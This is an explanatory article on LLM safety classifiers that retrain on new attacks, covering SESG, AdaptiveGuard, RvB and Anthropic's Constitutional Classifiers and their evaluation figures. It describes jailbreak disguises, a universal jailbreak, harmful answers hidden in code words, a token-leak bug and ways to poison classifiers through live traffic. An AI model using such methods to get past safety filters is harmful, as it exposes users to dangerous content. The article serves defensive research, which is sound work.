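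From April to June 2026, Sangfor needed to address 15 new threats, and SESG closed 14 of them. Staff had previously managed three or four a month. The remaining threat was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG failed to close it in two rounds because the models that write its records are weak in such languages, so staff took over.

"Closed" here means that a version passed the company's own rule, and the detailed results cover only six of the 15 threats. Two of the paper's eight authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there, so people connected to the vendor ran the evaluation. However, they released test sets for all six threats, so other teams can check the scores. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks spread over a longer conversation.

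### Updating automatically with AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts its own updates. The researchers developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot. The classifier is a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model.

For each message, the system measures how far the classifier's internal representation is from the average safe example and from the average unsafe one. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the training examples vary. With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the examples average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a message at 16 has a distance of 3. A message far from both averages counts as out of distribution and triggers a small update using LoRA, which trains a few added weights and leaves the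 original ones fixed.

The researchers tested the classifier on 1,050 prompts disguised with ten known attacks and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were disguised. The classifier needed a median of two updates, each on one prompt, to reach its best detection rate on a new attack.

The detector works less well when the subject is new but the wording is ordinary. In the comparison by Ming and colleagues, it never flagged false claims about territory or dangerous safety advice, so AdaptiveGuard did not learn either threat. AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores were 18.8 on the territorial claims and 70.1 on the safety advice, while SESG's final classifier scored above 99 on both. SESG depended less on automatic detection because people could report the failure.

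False alarms are a bigger problem for a system that trains on whatever it flags. The published precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If 100 of 100,000 live messages used a new attack, it would flag about 95 of those and almost 3,500 ordinary messages. If the system then trained on every flagged message as unsafe, most of its new examples would be mislabeled. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their update experiments by using only disguised prompts that the detector had correctly caught, but they describe no step in which someone checks the labels of live messages.

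The evidence that updates preserve AdaptiveGuard's earlier performance is also limited. After the updates, its F1 on ordinary prompts was about 85%, almost unchanged. But 640 of these 954 prompts are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 80.3%. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA gave an F1 of 80.0%, so that version may have flagged nearly everything. Yang and colleagues also trained one classifier on all ten attacks in turn, but they tested it on each attack only right after training on that attack. The perfect scores from that experiment therefore do not show whether the classifier could still detect earlier attacks.

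### Updating rules instead of weights

*RvB* avoids retraining. Its guardrail is a general language model, GPT-4o-mini, which judges prompts by written rules. After each round, the same model reads the prompts that got through and writes broader rules to cover them. The system then tests the new rules on harmless prompts, three for every harmful one.

By the fourth round, an attacker needed an average of 11.1 attempts per success, up from 1.5 in the baseline. Later rules also blocked more of the earlier attacks while blocking few harmless prompts. At the prices the researchers used, the four rounds would cost about $11 in total.

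Staff can read a rule before adding it and delete it if it causes trouble, which is much harder to do with a change to a model's weights. But a general language model has to process the rules with each prompt, and the list grows over time. The guardrail still missed more than half of the newest attacks after four rounds. Written rules could be a useful temporary fix while a smaller classifier is being retrained.

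### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers show what a large developer considers practical in production, although its published method is only partly an adversarial loop. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless categories. A model that was not trained to refuse harmful requests writes examples for each category, which are then translated, paraphrased and disguised. For automated red teaming, the researchers give a model descriptions of known attack techniques and ask it for new attacks, but they do not train it on the classifier's errors.

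The generated attacks improved the prototype, but the team left them out of the next version because many supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels noisy. The researchers recommend checking that an unrestricted model gives a harmful answer to each attack. This also catches some label drift, since a request that has become harmless will usually get a harmless answer.

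In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues also ran a loop aimed at false positives. They found harmless categories that a classifier often blocked, added them to the constitution and retrained the classifier. It then blocked fewer harmless requests, but they give no figures. Any company that receives complaints about blocked requests could run a similar loop without a trained attacker.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which would be unacceptable in normal use. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on attacks, but none submitted a method that answered all ten target questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. A later version, which guarded against chemical weapons questions, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. It increased computing costs by 23.7%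 and cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak, an attack strategy that works on many questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design to reduce these drawbacks. The new classifier reads the chatbot's answer together with the user's question, because attackers had learned to hide harmful answers in code words that make sense only in context. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, checks all traffic. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two classifiers' scores. The table compares the designs, with computation measured relative to the team's own version of the first-generation system.

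| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less than the first, but whether it is more robust is less certain. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the first. If the final system were only as robust as the first, attackers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

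Most of the apparent improvement in refusals, from the 2025 paper's increase of 0.38 points to the final system's rate of 0.05%, came before the new design. The team's own version of the first-generation system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Most of the changes concern the system's design, not repeated training on its errors. Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving the system further with training data that better represents production traffic and with automated red teaming. Staged systems complicate an adversarial loop. If the probe lets a harmful message through, the larger classifier never sees it, so retraining the larger classifier cannot fix that error. Developers need to run the generator against the whole system and record which stage failed. They would also have to retrain the probe when they replace the chatbot whose activations it reads.

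### Poisoned traffic

If a classifier learns from live messages, anyone who can send messages can try to influence it. An attacker might send many harmless questions in an unusual dialect so that the classifier learns to treat the dialect as a sign of harm. Another attacker might try to get harmful requests into the training data with the label "safe".

A small amount of bad evidence can have a large effect. When SESG expands 30 examples into 4,000 records, each example accounts for about 130 records on average, so three planted examples could influence about 400. Ming and colleagues keep the manual confirmation step partly to make the loop hard to poison, but they report no attempt to poison it. AdaptiveGuard has no such step, and a single unusual message can trigger an update.

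Staff are also easier to mislead if they see only a group of similar messages. Developers can show them how many accounts the messages came from, limit how many examples one account can contribute, and require reports from more than one customer before treating a pattern as widespread. An attacker with many accounts could still get around these limits, so developers still need a fixed test set of harmless messages.

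### Private messages and leaked attacks

Live failures, like other real prompts, can identify the people who wrote them. SESG's pool of plain requests comes from production traffic and internal attack exercises. Its six main test sets come mostly from customers' traffic, and anyone can download them. Ming and colleagues do not describe how they removed personal details. A company that uses another developer's model to imitate its examples may also be sending customers' messages to that developer.

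Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic were more cautious in 2025, paying contractors to write harmless examples and using no production data for that part of the training set. This protects users' privacy but makes the training data less like real traffic. A compromise is to have staff rewrite the confirmed examples without identifying details, give the generator only the rewritten versions, and delete the originals after a fixed period.

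Leaked hard examples can still help attackers after retraining, because other companies' classifiers may miss the same prompts. Several of the public classifiers that Ming and colleagues tested did badly on the released sets. The *RvB* team decided not to release its attacking agent as a tool that works without the defence.

### Regressions and rollback

SESG's routing rule compares each new version only with the one before it, so small losses can add up. The F1 score for an earlier threat could fall from 98 to 93, then 88, then 83, and each version would still pass. In the six published rounds, no earlier threat's score fell by even one point between deployed versions, but a longer run needs a stricter rule. Comparing each threat's score with its best earlier score would stop a slow decline.

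The rule also doesn't cover ordinary traffic. Before release, developers can run a new version in the background on live messages without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month. A team with a 16-hour cycle cannot wait that long, but 100,000 messages are enough to notice a large change. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the new version would flag about 50 of them, give or take 7. If it flags 100, staff should read those messages before releasing the new version.

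Faults can also come from the software around the classifier. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier could not have fixed this, so each release needs a test of the complete system, from the user's message to the text on the screen.

If a release goes wrong, developers need to restore the old classifier together with its old threshold, because the new threshold may not suit the old classifier's scores. Restoring it also brings back the weakness that the new version was meant to fix. Until a corrected version is ready, staff can cover that weakness with a temporary written rule or manual review of suspicious messages.
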